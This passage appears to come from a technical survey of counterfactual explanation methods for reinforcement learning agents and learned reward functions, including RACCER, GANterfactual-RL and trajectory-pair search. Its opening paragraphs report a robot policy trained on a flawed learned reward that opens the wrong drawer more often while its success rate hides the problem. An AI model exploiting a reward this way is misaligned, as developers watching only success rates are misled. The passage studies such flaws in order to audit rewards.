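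To predict how this flaw would affect behaviour, they use a standard result about training that maximises reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each run is its probability under the initial policy times e^(r/β), where r is the run's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all runs. Under Robometer, the overall average was 0.32 and wrong-drawer runs averaged more, so the robot should open the wrong drawer more often after training. Under the re-rendered reward, the overall average was 0.27 and wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.19, so it should do so less often.

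In simulation, training on Robometer raised the share of runs that ended with only the wrong drawer open from 14% to 25%, compared with 16% after training on the re-rendered reward. On a physical arm, the share was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the re-rendered reward. The success rate also rose under both rewards, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the problem. Luo and colleagues made the Robometer prediction for this drawer task after training, but they made seven of their nine predictions beforehand, and all nine held. The edit alone would not have been enough, because the overall average of 0.32 comes from running the initial policy and scoring its behavior.

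## From altered states to altered actions in explanations of agents

Most automatic methods for generating counterfactuals explain policies, so the output that changes is the agent's action, not a reward. Some generate a new state, some search only among states the agent can reach, and others change the agent's past actions and let the environment produce the resulting states.

### Searching a latent space

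In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) worked with Atari games. Given a frame in which the agent moves left, for example, their method generates a similar frame in which it would move right.

The agent is a neural network. Its second-to-last layer reduces the input to 256 numbers, and its last layer converts these into a probability for each action. The space of all such vectors is the network's latent space. The method has four steps:

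1. Run the frame through the agent's network and take the 256 numbers.
2. Compress them into a vector w₀ of 128 numbers, using a separately trained network that places similar internal states of the agent close together.
3. Starting from w₀, use gradient descent to find the w that minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a')), where π(a') is the probability at w of the wanted action a'.
4. Give a generator network the action probabilities at this w, together with a summary of the original frame, and let it draw the new frame.

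Like the loss of Wachter and colleagues, the expression in step 3 has one part for distance and one for output. But its distance is measured between two internal states of the network, and a change that is small by this measure may not look small to a person.

Step 4 works only if the summary contains no information about the agent's original choice. Otherwise the generator could redraw the old frame from the summary and ignore the new probabilities. Olson and colleagues therefore trained the summarising network against another network that predicted the action probabilities from the summary.

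In a first study, 30 people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. Some generated frames were plainly impossible. One from Seaquest contained two of the player's submarines, although no training frame did.

The frames were useful despite their impossible details. Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, but masked the player's ship out of one agent's input. Of 30 participants, 17 identified the flawed agent after watching videos of both, and 27 did so after studying generated frames with the changes highlighted. Most of them (60%) also worked out what was missing from its input, because the ship never moved in the frames generated for that agent.

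Another 30 participants saw real frames instead. For each original, the researchers searched 25 million stored frames for the nearest one, in latent space, in which the agent acted differently. The number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14, which may be due to chance, and only 17% of participants identified the flaw. These frames had all occurred in the game, but the nearest match often had many more or fewer aliens, or came from after a restart, and participants could not tell which difference mattered. An alternative must therefore be both feasible and close enough to the original for the relevant difference to stand out.

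To explain a reward function this way, a developer would have to search the reward network's own latent space, replace π(a') with the reward, and decide how large a change in reward to ask for. Olson and colleagues did not attempt this, but they hoped to apply similar ideas to the agent's value network, which predicts future return.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

Olson's training does not directly penalise the generator when the agent fails to take the wanted action in the new frame. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, found that the agent usually does not take that action. They treat the problem as image translation, the technique that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. Their categories are frames grouped by the agent's action, such as going left or going right.

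They let a trained agent play, labelled each frame with the action it chose, removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. They then trained an existing translation network, StarGAN, with three penalties. The first applies if a second network can distinguish StarGAN's frames from real ones, and the second if that network does not assign the new frame to the wanted action. The third applies if StarGAN cannot recover the original frame by translating the new one back. This penalty discourages changes unrelated to the action.

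Five Pacman and Space Invaders agents took the target action in 46% to 70% of the translated frames, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson's method. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, but the generator produces only one, so Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of it. The copies showed no motion, which may explain some of the failures.

Huber and colleagues' user study bears more directly on reward functions than Olson's. They trained three Pacman agents on different hand-written rewards: the game's default, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most; a reward for power pills only; and a reward of 1 for every step survived. Participants saw five frames per agent and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy, in effect guessing what its reward function favoured. Participants averaged 0.8 out of 3 points without explanations, 1.18 with Olson's frames and 1.65 with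 translated frames. But the explanations did not help them choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also takes knowledge of the game, since people often assume that the agent that lives longest scores most.

To use this method on a reward function, a developer would sort frames by reward instead of by action. This is easy in Atari, because each step either scores or does not. For a reward function with a continuous output, the developer would have to divide the range into bands, and the boundaries would be arbitrary because reward values have no natural scale. Using four copies of a frame would also be a problem, because the Seaquest reward model that Michaud and colleagues studied detected changes in the score display from one frame to the next, and identical frames contain no such changes.

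### Similar frames that are many moves apart

Both methods keep the new frame similar to the old one, but similarity on screen is a poor guide to the number of moves between them. Suppose the distance between two Pacman frames is the sum of the changes in all pixels. Moving a ghost changes the pixels at its old and new positions. If those positions don't overlap and the background is plain, this sum is the same whether the ghost has moved a short way along the corridor or to the far corner of the maze. Conversely, a single move in Crazy Climber can change most of the image, because the climber stays at the same height on screen and the whole building scrolls down.

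Generated frames can also break the game's rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a frame from Olson's method in which Ms Pacman is missing.

Some researchers deliberately allow such states. *STACHE* (2025) describes a search method for states made of separate factors, such as an agent's row and column. Starting from the original state, it changes one factor by one unit at a time and visits states in order of distance. It thus finds the exact set of states around the original in which the agent still chooses the same action, and the nearest states in which it doesn't. The search does not use the environment's dynamics, so a researcher can test the policy in situations that may never arise in normal play. This has the same benefit and risk as the impossible grids in CoinFlipGoal.

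### Looking only where actions can lead

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, put their own earlier demand for temporal distance into practice. Their method does not construct a state directly. It looks for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to a state in which the agent would choose the wanted action a'. It scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be small:

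- Reachability: the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity: 1 minus the probability that the agent would itself choose the actions in A.
- Stochastic certainty: 1 minus the probability that, once A has been carried out, the agent does choose a'.

If the agent would choose each of three actions with probability 0.8, the fidelity term is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Gajcin and Dusparic included this term because we learn little about an agent's behaviour from a path it would never take. The last term matters because the environment can change while the agent follows the path. In their main test, a 5 × 5 grid where the agent must shoot a dragon, trees can regrow and block a line of fire that was clear when the agent set out.

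The loss is a weighted sum of the three. The search builds a tree with x at its root. In each of 300 rounds, it picks a promising or little-explored state, tries every action there, scores the resulting states and passes the scores back towards the root. To estimate certainty, it runs the action sequence 10 times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing a'. Finally, it discards all states in which the agent does not choose a' and returns the best remaining state, along with the actions that lead to it.

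The second test was Frozen Lake, another small grid, where an agent on ice may fail to move. The table compares RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, in both tests.

| | Dragon grid: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon grid: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a state | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| State obeys the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
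| Agent takes the wanted action there | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

A counterfactual state can be very similar to the original state and still be hard or impossible to reach from it. On a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, the states from GANterfactual-RL averaged 0.98 in the dragon grid and 0.90 in Frozen Lake. Gajcin and Dusparic then searched for each of these states among those up to 20 actions away, and gave it the worst reachability score, 1, if they did not find it. The scores averaged 0.98 in the dragon grid and 1.0 in Frozen Lake, so they can have found almost none of the states. In the dragon grid, the generator often added or removed trees and walls, which the agent may have no way of doing. The search did not cover every possible sequence of 20 actions, so a few of the missing states may be reachable.

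Some of RACCER's advantages follow from its design, since it cannot return a state that breaks the rules or one in which the agent takes an action other than the wanted one. But it sometimes returns nothing. This happened in 123 of 500 cases in the dragon grid, and in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never take the wanted action. In Frozen Lake it happened in 77 of 400 cases, only 5 of which had a possible answer.

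Gajcin and Dusparic also showed explanations from the two methods to 121 people and asked them to predict the agents' actions in new states. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 76% of the time and the others 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants then had to say which of two agents avoided costly actions and which finished quickly. The agents had learned from different reward functions, so this was a question about objectives. The RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would have given 50%. People can evidently learn to predict what an agent will do without learning what it is rewarded for.

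To adapt RACCER to a reward function, a developer would replace the test for a' with a condition on the reward. They would also drop the fidelity term, because an auditor wants to know about the reward for behaviour that the current agent avoids. The tree search could stay if a simulator is available. Scoring the whole path, not just its last state, would make sense because the agent collects reward along the way. The path would also need a comparison, such as what the agent actually did next from x.

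*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations for agents have so far been applied only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

### "Had the agent acted otherwise" in a random environment

Changing past actions removes the need to invent states, but in a random environment we must also decide how to treat the randomness. Suppose the cleaning robot can reach its charger by a ramp, which works on 60% of days, or by a corridor, which works on 80%. Today the robot took the ramp and failed. Would it have reached the charger by the corridor?

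One answer is 80%, the corridor's usual success rate. This treats the alternative as a fresh attempt with new chance events. But the question was about today, and the failure on the ramp may be evidence about today's conditions, in a way that depends on why the ramp fails.

Suppose a weak battery caused the failure. On 40% of days the charge is too low for the ramp, and on half of those days it is also too low for the flat corridor. Since the ramp failed today, the corridor would have worked with probability 50%. Now suppose crowds caused the failure instead. They block the ramp on 40% of days and the corridor on another 20%, but never both on the same day. Since the ramp was blocked today, the corridor was certainly clear.

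| Chance that the corridor would have worked | After a failure on the ramp | After a success on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| New chance events | 80% | 80% |
| Same events, weak battery | 50% | 100% |
| Same events, crowds | 100% | 67% |

The battery story and the crowd story imply the same success rates for both routes, so we couldn't tell them apart even with an infinitely long record of how often each route works. Replaying the same events requires a structural causal model, which specifies how each outcome depends on the action and on hidden chance events. A simulator's code contains such a model, so a developer who reuses the same random draws gets the answer that code implies. Another simulator with the same probabilities could give a different answer.

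The right answer depends on the question. Finding out whether the ramp was to blame for today's failure requires replaying the same events. A developer who wants to know which route a reward function gives the robot an incentive to take needs new events, because a trained policy will face new days. If reaching the charger earns 10 and failing earns 0, the corridor is worth 8 on average and the ramp 6. Replaying the same events also gives this difference of 2, but only when averaged over all days. On days when the ramp failed, the corridor's average advantage is 5 in the battery story, 10 in the crowd story and 8 with new events. A developer who builds pairs only from failed runs will therefore overestimate the advantage with either method.

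### Changing a few past actions and keeping the luck

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) start with a recorded sequence of states and actions that had a disappointing total reward. They keep the same chance events and look for a sequence that differs in at most k actions and would have turned out better. In their example, a doctor wants to know which few decisions, made differently, could have improved a patient's prognosis.

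They use a causal model that Oberst and Sontag proposed in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). In this model, each possible next state s receives a random number U_s from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. The environment moves to the state with the largest value of

log P(s | current state, action) + U_s

Over many draws, each state comes up with probability P. To answer a counterfactual question, Tsirtsis and colleagues follow the three steps of Karimi and colleagues' salary example. They work out which values of U fit what happened, change the action, and recompute the next state with those values. Many values of U usually fit, so they draw 1,000 sets to get new probabilities that apply only to this recorded sequence.

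The model has a property called counterfactual stability. If state i followed the original action, another state j can replace it only if changing the action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. With two outcomes, this gives the same answers as the battery story. After a success on the ramp, switching to the corridor multiplies the probability of success by 0.8/0.6 and the probability of failure by 0.2/0.4, so success cannot turn into failure. This assumption is reasonable for batteries but wrong for crowds, and it is impossible to tell from the data which applies.

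Given these probabilities, the best changes can be computed exactly. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps from state s with c changes left. It is the larger of two values. The first, for keeping the recorded action, is that action's reward plus the expected value of h(s', r − 1, c), where s' is the next state. The second, for taking the best other action, is that action's reward plus the expected value of h(s', r − 1, c − 1). The computation works backwards from the last step, and its running time grows with n²mTk for n states, m actions, T steps and k changes.

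Because the next states are still partly uncertain, the result is a rule that gives the best action for each way things could have gone. One recorded sequence can therefore have several explanations. In tests on artificial environments, the number of distinct explanations rose quickly with k when the environment was very random, so Tsirtsis and colleagues recommended a small k.

They also applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-level scale, the action was which of 11 themes the therapist chose for the session, and the reward was higher for milder symptoms. For most patients, even the best changes of theme would have made little difference. The expected total reward improved by more than 3% for 20% of patients, and by 9.5% for one patient, with up to three changes.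 The method suggested replacing some of this patient's sessions on cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation, particularly around the time the depression began to worsen again. A psychologist who had worked on the trial called this sensible, because restructuring is very hard to do when symptoms are severe. The psychologist's opinion supports the advice but not the 9.5% figure, which depends on the causal model. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on that model, and they did not test the explanations on therapists.

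Of these methods, this one would need the fewest changes to explain a reward function. It already compares two sequences that start in the same state, and the algorithm uses the reward only as a table of numbers, so a developer could replace the true reward with R_θ. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume the reward is correct and look for better actions, whereas an auditor would question the reward and examine which sequences it scores highly. The auditor would also want alternatives with a lower reward, which the same algorithm finds if it minimises instead of maximising. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs a short list of states and their transition probabilities, which is realistic for five levels of severity but not for camera images.

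### Changing continuous actions

Counting changed actions makes little sense when actions are quantities. An insulin pump can deliver slightly more at every step, which changes every action, but by very little. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure how far each action a moves to a new value a':

D = Σ |a − a'| / (|a| + δ)

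The sum runs over all steps, and the small constant δ prevents division by zero. D measures each change relative to the original value. With δ = 0.01, raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units adds 0.75 to D, but adding the same 0.03 units where the original dose was zero adds 3. The measure therefore favours adjusting existing doses over introducing new ones.

Dong and colleagues look for the alternative with the smallest D among those that start in the same state and earn a higher total reward G. In practice they train a policy to maximise G − λD, where λ sets how heavily departures from the original are penalised. The policy receives the ordinary reward at each step, and λD is subtracted at the end. In one illustration, a simulated patient's hour of treatment earned 12.8, and an alternative with D = 1.13 earned 13.7. The method can also impose rules, such as a fixed dose whenever blood glucose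 is below a certain level.

The method does not use a causal model. Its policy acts in the simulator, which draws new chance events each time, so in a random environment an alternative may earn more reward than the original partly through luck. Such luck can raise the measured success rate, because an original counts as improved if any one of a fixed number of alternatives earns more. The baseline reran the agent that had produced the originals, with the same number of attempts. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a small rocket, the baseline improved on 61% of the originals and the method on 81%. When the engines had to stay off in certain states, the method's figure fell to 31%. Each test set contained only 12 originals, although the training was repeated seven times.

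A counterfactual can also change the whole policy. In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, R. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to a policy that raises or lowers its average return to a chosen level.

If the learned reward function R_θ replaced the true reward, the method of Dong and colleagues would look for small changes to recorded behaviour that R_θ gives a higher reward. If a person can see that such a change makes the behaviour worse, R_θ has a flaw. The method needs only a simulator for training, not a list of states or transition probabilities, so it could handle larger problems than the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues. But as with any judgement based on a trained policy, failing to find such a change would prove little, because the training may have failed.

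## Pairs of partial trajectories: the definition and how pairs are found

A developer would have to adapt any of these methods before using it on a reward function. Wehner designed a method specifically for reward functions in the 2023 thesis, and Wehner and colleagues refined it in their 2024 paper. They first decided to alter a stretch of behaviour and report the average reward along it, rather than alter a single state and report its reward. This choice was meant to make every alternative feasible and let the reader see plans that take several steps.

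### What a pair contains

A counterfactual trajectory explanation, or CTE, has four parts:

{(t_org, r̄_org), (t_cf, r̄_cf)}

The original, t_org, is a partial trajectory cut from a run of the policy π_θ, and t_cf is the alternative. The learned reward function R_θ assigns them average rewards of r̄_org and r̄_cf, respectively. Both start in the same state sₙ, then follow different sequences of actions and receive different average rewards.

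The explanation is that R_θ gave an average reward of r̄_org because the agent took certain actions from sₙ, and would have given r̄_cf if the agent had taken certain other actions. The actions replace the variables in the classifier definition, and the average reward replaces the score. Wachter and colleagues held every other variable constant, but in a CTE only the starting state has to stay the same. The environment's rules determine what follows from the new actions.

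Wehner and colleagues illustrate this with a car that drives straight ahead and receives a reward of 4. A reader learns little from this number alone. In the alternative, the car swerves towards the other lane and receives 2, so the reader can guess that the function penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane. A second pair, in which the car drives steadily along the edge of its lane, would help to show which one it penalises.

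The shared start matters because two drives that begin in different places might differ in reward for that reason alone. If both begin in the same state and the environment involves no chance, the difference in actions accounts for the whole difference in reward. However, this is true only of the whole sequence of actions, so a reader cannot tell from a pair with five moves on each side which move mattered.

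Wehner and colleagues average the reward so that they can compare trajectories of different lengths fairly. Their definition allows the lengths to differ, but both of their search algorithms cut the original to the length of the alternative. The two partial trajectories in a pair are therefore equally long in practice, and comparing their average rewards gives the same ranking as comparing their totals.

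Each full run of π_θ yields one pair, and a search selects which part of the run to explain. In the classifier setting, a refused applicant asks about their own case, whereas here the algorithm picks both the case and the comparison. It considers an alternative from each state in the run and shows only the best one, so the reader cannot infer from these pairs how large the differences in reward usually are.

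### The six criteria

To define "best", Wehner and colleagues adapt six criteria from the literature on counterfactual explanations.

| Criterion | What they compute | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | absolute difference between r̄_org and r̄_cf | high |
| Proximity | distance between the two sets of states and actions | low |
| Diversity | difference from the pairs already shown | high |
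| State importance | −Σ π_θ(a) log π_θ(a), summed over the actions a available in sₙ | high |
| Realisticness | r̄_cf − r̄_org | high |
| Sparsity | length of t_org + length of t_cf | low |

They rescale each criterion to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight and add up the results to get a quality value, ρ. Rescaling requires each criterion's lowest and highest possible values, which aren't known in advance. They therefore generate 20 pairs with random weights, widen the assumed range wherever a value falls outside it, and repeat until the ranges stop changing.

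To suit the weights to the reader, Wehner and colleagues propose a calibration phase. They draw many sets of weights at random, generate pairs with each set, test how much the reader learns, and keep the set from which the reader learns most. This is practical when the reader is a proxy model, a trained network that stands in for a person, but a real person would have to study a new batch of pairs and take a new test for every set of weights.

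**Proximity** is measured by the modified Hausdorff distance, which comes from image matching. It treats each trajectory as a set of points, each consisting of a state and the action taken there. It averages the distance from each point in the first trajectory to the closest point in the second, does the same in the other direction, and takes the larger average.

This requires a distance between two points. The test environment is a grid representing a burning building, from which the agent rescues people. The distance is 1.5 times the number of cells between the agent's two positions, counted along rows and columns, plus 0.5 if the actions differ, plus a measure of how much the positions of the unrescued people differ. The formula is specific to this environment, and Wehner chose its weights by trying several and judging which results looked right.

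In the cleaning robot's grid, suppose the original goes up and then right, and the alternative goes right twice, through the water. The two points of the original are 0.5 and 1.5 from their closest matches, an average of 1. The two points of the alternative are 0.5 and 2 from theirs, an average of 1.25. The distance is the larger average, 1.25.

The measure ignores the order in which a trajectory visits its points. If one robot circles the four left-hand cells clockwise and another circles them anticlockwise, every point has a match in the same cell with a different action, and the distance is only 0.5, although a person watching would probably call the two behaviours very different. Ignoring order is reasonable here because R_θ scores each state and action separately, so the order of the visits doesn't affect the average reward.

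The **diversity** score adds up a pair's differences from earlier pairs in length, starting time and starting state, plus a term for direction. For length and starting time, it uses the average difference from the three most similar earlier pairs. A pair's direction is upward if the alternative has a higher reward than the original, and downward if it has a lower one. The direction term is the share of earlier pairs with the opposite direction, so after eight upward pairs and two downward ones, another downward pair gets 0.8 and another upward pair gets 0.2.

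These terms have different units. Starting times can differ by dozens of steps, while the direction term never exceeds 1, so starting time can dominate the score early in the sequence. Once there are hundreds of pairs, three of them will usually have started at nearly the same time as the new one, and the score will be low whatever the search does.

**State importance.** Researchers who explain policies had found that people learn more from critical states, where the agent's choice strongly affects the outcome. One way to identify these states is to compare the expected returns of the best and worst actions. Wehner's method does not estimate these returns, so it uses the policy's action probabilities instead. The stated aim is to start pairs in states where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.

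The formula appears to do the opposite. Wehner and colleagues call it negative entropy, but the minus sign in front makes it ordinary entropy, so maximising it selects states where the policy is most undecided. For example, if π_θ chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the formula gives 0.06, and if both probabilities are 0.5, it gives 0.69. The thesis prints the same formula under the same name, so it is unclear from the two texts whether the experiments favoured decided or undecided states. Any conclusion about whether state importance improves explanations depends on which they favoured.

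Wehner and colleagues judge **realisticness** by whether a policy trained on R_θ would be likely to produce the alternative, rather than by the alternative's closeness to the data. They reason that such a policy tends to produce behaviour with a high reward, so instead of calculating the probability, they subtract the original's average reward from the alternative's. Subtracting the original's average keeps the search from favouring parts of a run where rewards are easy to get.

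They could have measured the probability directly, because π_θ assigns one to every action. Gajcin and Dusparic did this for the fidelity criterion in RACCER. Behaviour that would earn a high reward but that the policy never learned has high realisticness and a low probability. The name "realisticness" is therefore misleading, but the measure is useful to an auditor, who has good reason to look at such behaviour because a better-trained policy might adopt it.

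It also tilts the search towards upward pairs. Suppose validity and realisticness have equal weight, and ignore the rescaling. An alternative whose average is one point higher than the original's then gains 2, one from each criterion, while an alternative whose average is one point lower gains 0, because it gains 1 from validity and loses 1 from realisticness. An auditor needs downward pairs too, and the direction term in the diversity score only weakly offsets this tilt.

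For sparsity, Wehner and colleagues reward short trajectories, which leave the reader less to compare, rather than counting the features that differ between states. Length doesn't determine how much two trajectories differ, since short ones can differ in many ways and long ones in only one. Rewarding shortness also works against the reason for using trajectories, because a pair with the best possible sparsity score has one move on each side and can't show a plan that takes several steps.

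Wehner considered two further criteria but left them out. The first would require the alternative to be closer to the original than other existing examples. The second would adapt each explanation to what the explainer thinks the reader already believes. The diversity score is a rough substitute for the second, since it reflects what the reader has seen but not what they have understood.

### Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization

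The main search algorithm, Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization (MCTO), adapts the kind of tree search that RACCER also uses. Each node of the tree is a partial trajectory, and each branch adds one action to it. An extra action, "stop", ends the alternative. MCTO calculates only the quality value ρ, and only once an alternative is complete, because most of the criteria compare two finished trajectories. Ordinary tree search instead collects rewards from the environment along the way.

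The algorithm takes each state of the original run in turn as the root of a tree. To choose the next action, it repeats four steps ten times:

1. Selection: go down the tree to a node that still has untried branches, preferring branches with a high value so far and branches with few visits.
2. Expansion: try one of the untried actions and add the resulting partial trajectory to the tree.
3. Simulation: continue with random actions, stopping with a probability of 0.35 at each step, and calculate ρ for the finished pair.
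4. Back-propagation: use ρ to update the value of every node on the path back to the root.

After ten rounds it commits to the action with the highest value and starts again from the new state. It continues until it chooses "stop" or the environment ends the run.

The selection step adds a bonus to each branch's value Q:

Q + 2C·√(2 ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has taken this branch, and C sets the size of the bonus. A branch with few visits gets a large bonus, so the search returns to it occasionally even if its first results were poor.

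A node's value is meant to be the average of all the ρ values that have passed through it. Wehner and colleagues print the update as Q = (ρ − Q)/N, which makes sense only as the amount to add to the old Q. Tree searches often discount results that lie many steps away. MCTO does not, because discounting would favour short alternatives, which the sparsity criterion already does.

The cleaning robot's grid is small enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose the learned reward function gives the true rewards (−5 for water, 10 for the charger, −1 elsewhere). The policy goes up, right, right and down, and receives −1, −1, −1 and 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ρ be validity plus 0.6 times realisticness, without rescaling. An alternative whose average reward is d points above the original's then scores 1.6d, and one that is d points below scores 0.4d.

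The first tree starts in the bottom-left cell. These could be its first three rounds:

| Round | Alternative | Its average reward | Original, same length | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, stop | −5 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | up, right, down, stop | −2.33 | −1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | right, right (charger) | 2.5 | −1 | 5.6 |

By round 3, the search has tried each first move once, so their bonuses are equal and it selects "right", which has the higher value. It then adds a second "right", which reaches the charger and ends the run. The value of starting with "right" becomes 3.6, the average of 1.6 and 5.6. With C = 0.5, the totals in round 4 are about 4.6 for "right" and 2.0 for "up", so the search selects "right" again.

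After ten rounds it will very probably commit to "right", and after ten more to "right" again. The alternative that reaches the charger through the water has an average reward of 2.5, while the original, cut to its first two moves, averages −1. Without the cut, the original would include the move into the charger and average 1.75, so most of the difference in this pair comes from cutting the original short.

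MCTO then builds trees from the other three cells on the original route. In the top-right cell, the policy moves down to the charger and receives 10. The best alternative there is to move left, which gives −1. This is 11 points lower, so ρ is 4.4, and MCTO selects the pair through the water, which scores 5.6. If realisticness had no weight, MCTO would select the pair at the charger, with a score of 11. Both pairs are true of the same reward function, but the weights determine whether the reader is shown a shortcut through the water or the value of the charger.

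The published pseudocode does not require the alternative trajectory to differ from the original. An identical pair would have zero validity but perfect proximity, so it could in principle score highest if validity had a low weight.

### Deviate and Continue

The second algorithm, Deviate and Continue (DaC), is simpler. From each state of the original run, it draws actions from π_θ until one leads to a state other than the one the original reached at that step. It does this three times in a row, then samples actions from π_θ without this restriction. Before each further move, the alternative ends with probability 0.55. Finally, DaC cuts the original to the same length, calculates ρ for the single candidate from each starting state, and returns the best candidate.

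In the robot's grid, the original trajectory first goes up from the bottom-left cell. The only other move is right, into the water, so DaC takes it. From there, DaC would reject "up" because it leads to the top-middle cell, where the original trajectory also is after its second move. DaC accepts "right", which leads to the charger and ends the run before a third deviation. The resulting pair is the same one that MCTO found.

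From the top-left cell, the original goes right. DaC's alternative must go down, back to the start. If the policy then favours going up and right, as it normally does, the alternative returns to the top-left cell and reaches the top-middle one by the time the original has reached the charger. The alternative's average reward is −1 and the original's is 2.67, so this pair shows how much the detour lowers the average over three moves.

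With these settings, the alternative has a 45% chance of containing any free moves after the three deviations, and on average it contains fewer than one. The "continue" part of the algorithm therefore adds little, and most of the alternative is forced deviation. These deviations are still plausible because the actions come from the policy. If π_θ chooses the original action with probability 0.9 and two others with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02, and all three lead to different states, DaC picks the likelier of the two others 80% of the time.

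According to Wehner, the main weakness of DaC is that nothing guides its exploration. It makes one attempt from each state and cannot use a good result to look for a better one nearby. As a baseline, Wehner also generated pairs by choosing a random starting state and taking random actions.

### What feasibility costs

Both algorithms build alternatives by taking legal actions from a state that actually occurred, which guarantees, under several conditions, that every state in the alternative can occur too.

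Both methods need an environment that can be reset to an earlier state, which Wehner and colleagues list as a limitation. MCTO resets the environment very often. With 70 starting states, three choices of action from each and ten rounds per choice, it simulates 2,100 playouts to produce a single pair, while DaC needs only 70 short runs. Both methods also assume that the original trajectory continues long enough after the starting state to match the alternative's length. This always holds in the burning building, where every run lasts 75 steps, but not in the robot's grid, where the original needs only one move from the top-right cell to the charger and an alternative could take more.

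Dong and colleagues train a policy that produces alternatives for a whole set of recorded trajectories, such as a patient's glucose control over a certain period, so they don't need a separate search for each one. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each new alternative takes only one run. The policy is deterministic, so it recommends a specific dose of insulin rather than a range of doses with probabilities. This would be a drawback for someone auditing a reward function, because a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the auditor could not get a second, different comparison from the same starting point.

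The second condition is that every pair starts in a state that π_θ visits, because every original comes from π_θ. Alternatives are usually a few moves long, so they cannot get far from that state. If the cleaning robot never enters the kitchen, its owner will see almost nothing of how the reward function scores behaviour there, even though a policy trained in another building might spend most of its time in a kitchen.

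The definition of a CTE doesn't impose this restriction, since it only requires the two trajectories to share a start. A developer could take originals from human demonstrations or from an older policy. Wehner also describes a method by Frost and colleagues for explaining policies, in which a separate exploration policy takes the agent to an unusual state and the agent's own policy then takes over. The same method would give an auditor unusual starting points.

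The third condition, which applies only to MCTO, saves time by removing branches for actions whose probability under π_θ is at or below a threshold. The thesis and the main text of the paper give this threshold as 0.003, while an appendix gives it as 0.03. Wehner and colleagues found that the threshold did not significantly change the quality value. But the quality value doesn't measure whether the pairs cover rare behaviour, so this finding doesn't show that pruning is harmless.

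Even the lower threshold excludes behaviour that is not especially rare. An action with a probability of 0.003 at every step would occur at least once in about 20% of 75-step runs. With a threshold of 0.03, the search could exclude actions that occur in about 90% of runs.

MCTO excludes many actions that an auditor would want to know about. A well-trained policy avoids whatever the reward function penalises. If π_θ drives into the water with a probability of 0.002, MCTO will not show the reward for doing so. DaC would show it if driving into the water were the only way to deviate, but it would need 500 draws on average to pick that action. The policy may also give an action a low probability because training never discovered the high reward that follows it, and MCTO would prune it too.

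Pruning also conflicts with the stated aim of starting in critical states. The more strongly π_θ favours one action, the more of the other actions fall below the threshold. If it chooses "up" with probability 0.998 and "right" with probability 0.002, only "up" remains in the tree, and the original trajectory already makes that move.

A developer could set the threshold to zero, but this would make the tree much wider. In the burning building, the agent can walk in four directions, interact in four directions or stand still, which gives nine actions in each state and 729 sequences of three actions. With ten rounds per move, MCTO would try only a small fraction of these sequences.

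## What a reward difference between two trajectories says about incentives

After a search finds a pair of trajectories, the reader still has to interpret the difference between their average rewards. An average over a few steps can suggest the wrong incentive, even when the trajectories and the arithmetic are correct.

### Three steps or five

This constructed example uses the true reward from the Delft group's burning building, +10 for each person rescued and +1 for each step at a fire extinguisher, but in a simpler building. The agent starts on the extinguisher's cell, and every step that ends there earns 1. Only two people need rescuing, and the agent can reach both from a single cell three moves away.

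In branch A the agent stays at the extinguisher. In branch B it walks for three steps and then rescues the two people.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Branch B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

If the trajectories stop after three steps, A averages 1 and B averages 0, and a reader would conclude that the function favours staying put. Extending the same trajectories to four steps puts B ahead by 2.5 to 1, and extending them to five puts it ahead by 4 to 1.

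This is a practical concern because MCTO's pairs averaged fewer than three steps. A search that favours short pairs and large reward differences will also tend to start beside the people, where a single move makes a difference of 10, and the explanation then leaves out the walk.

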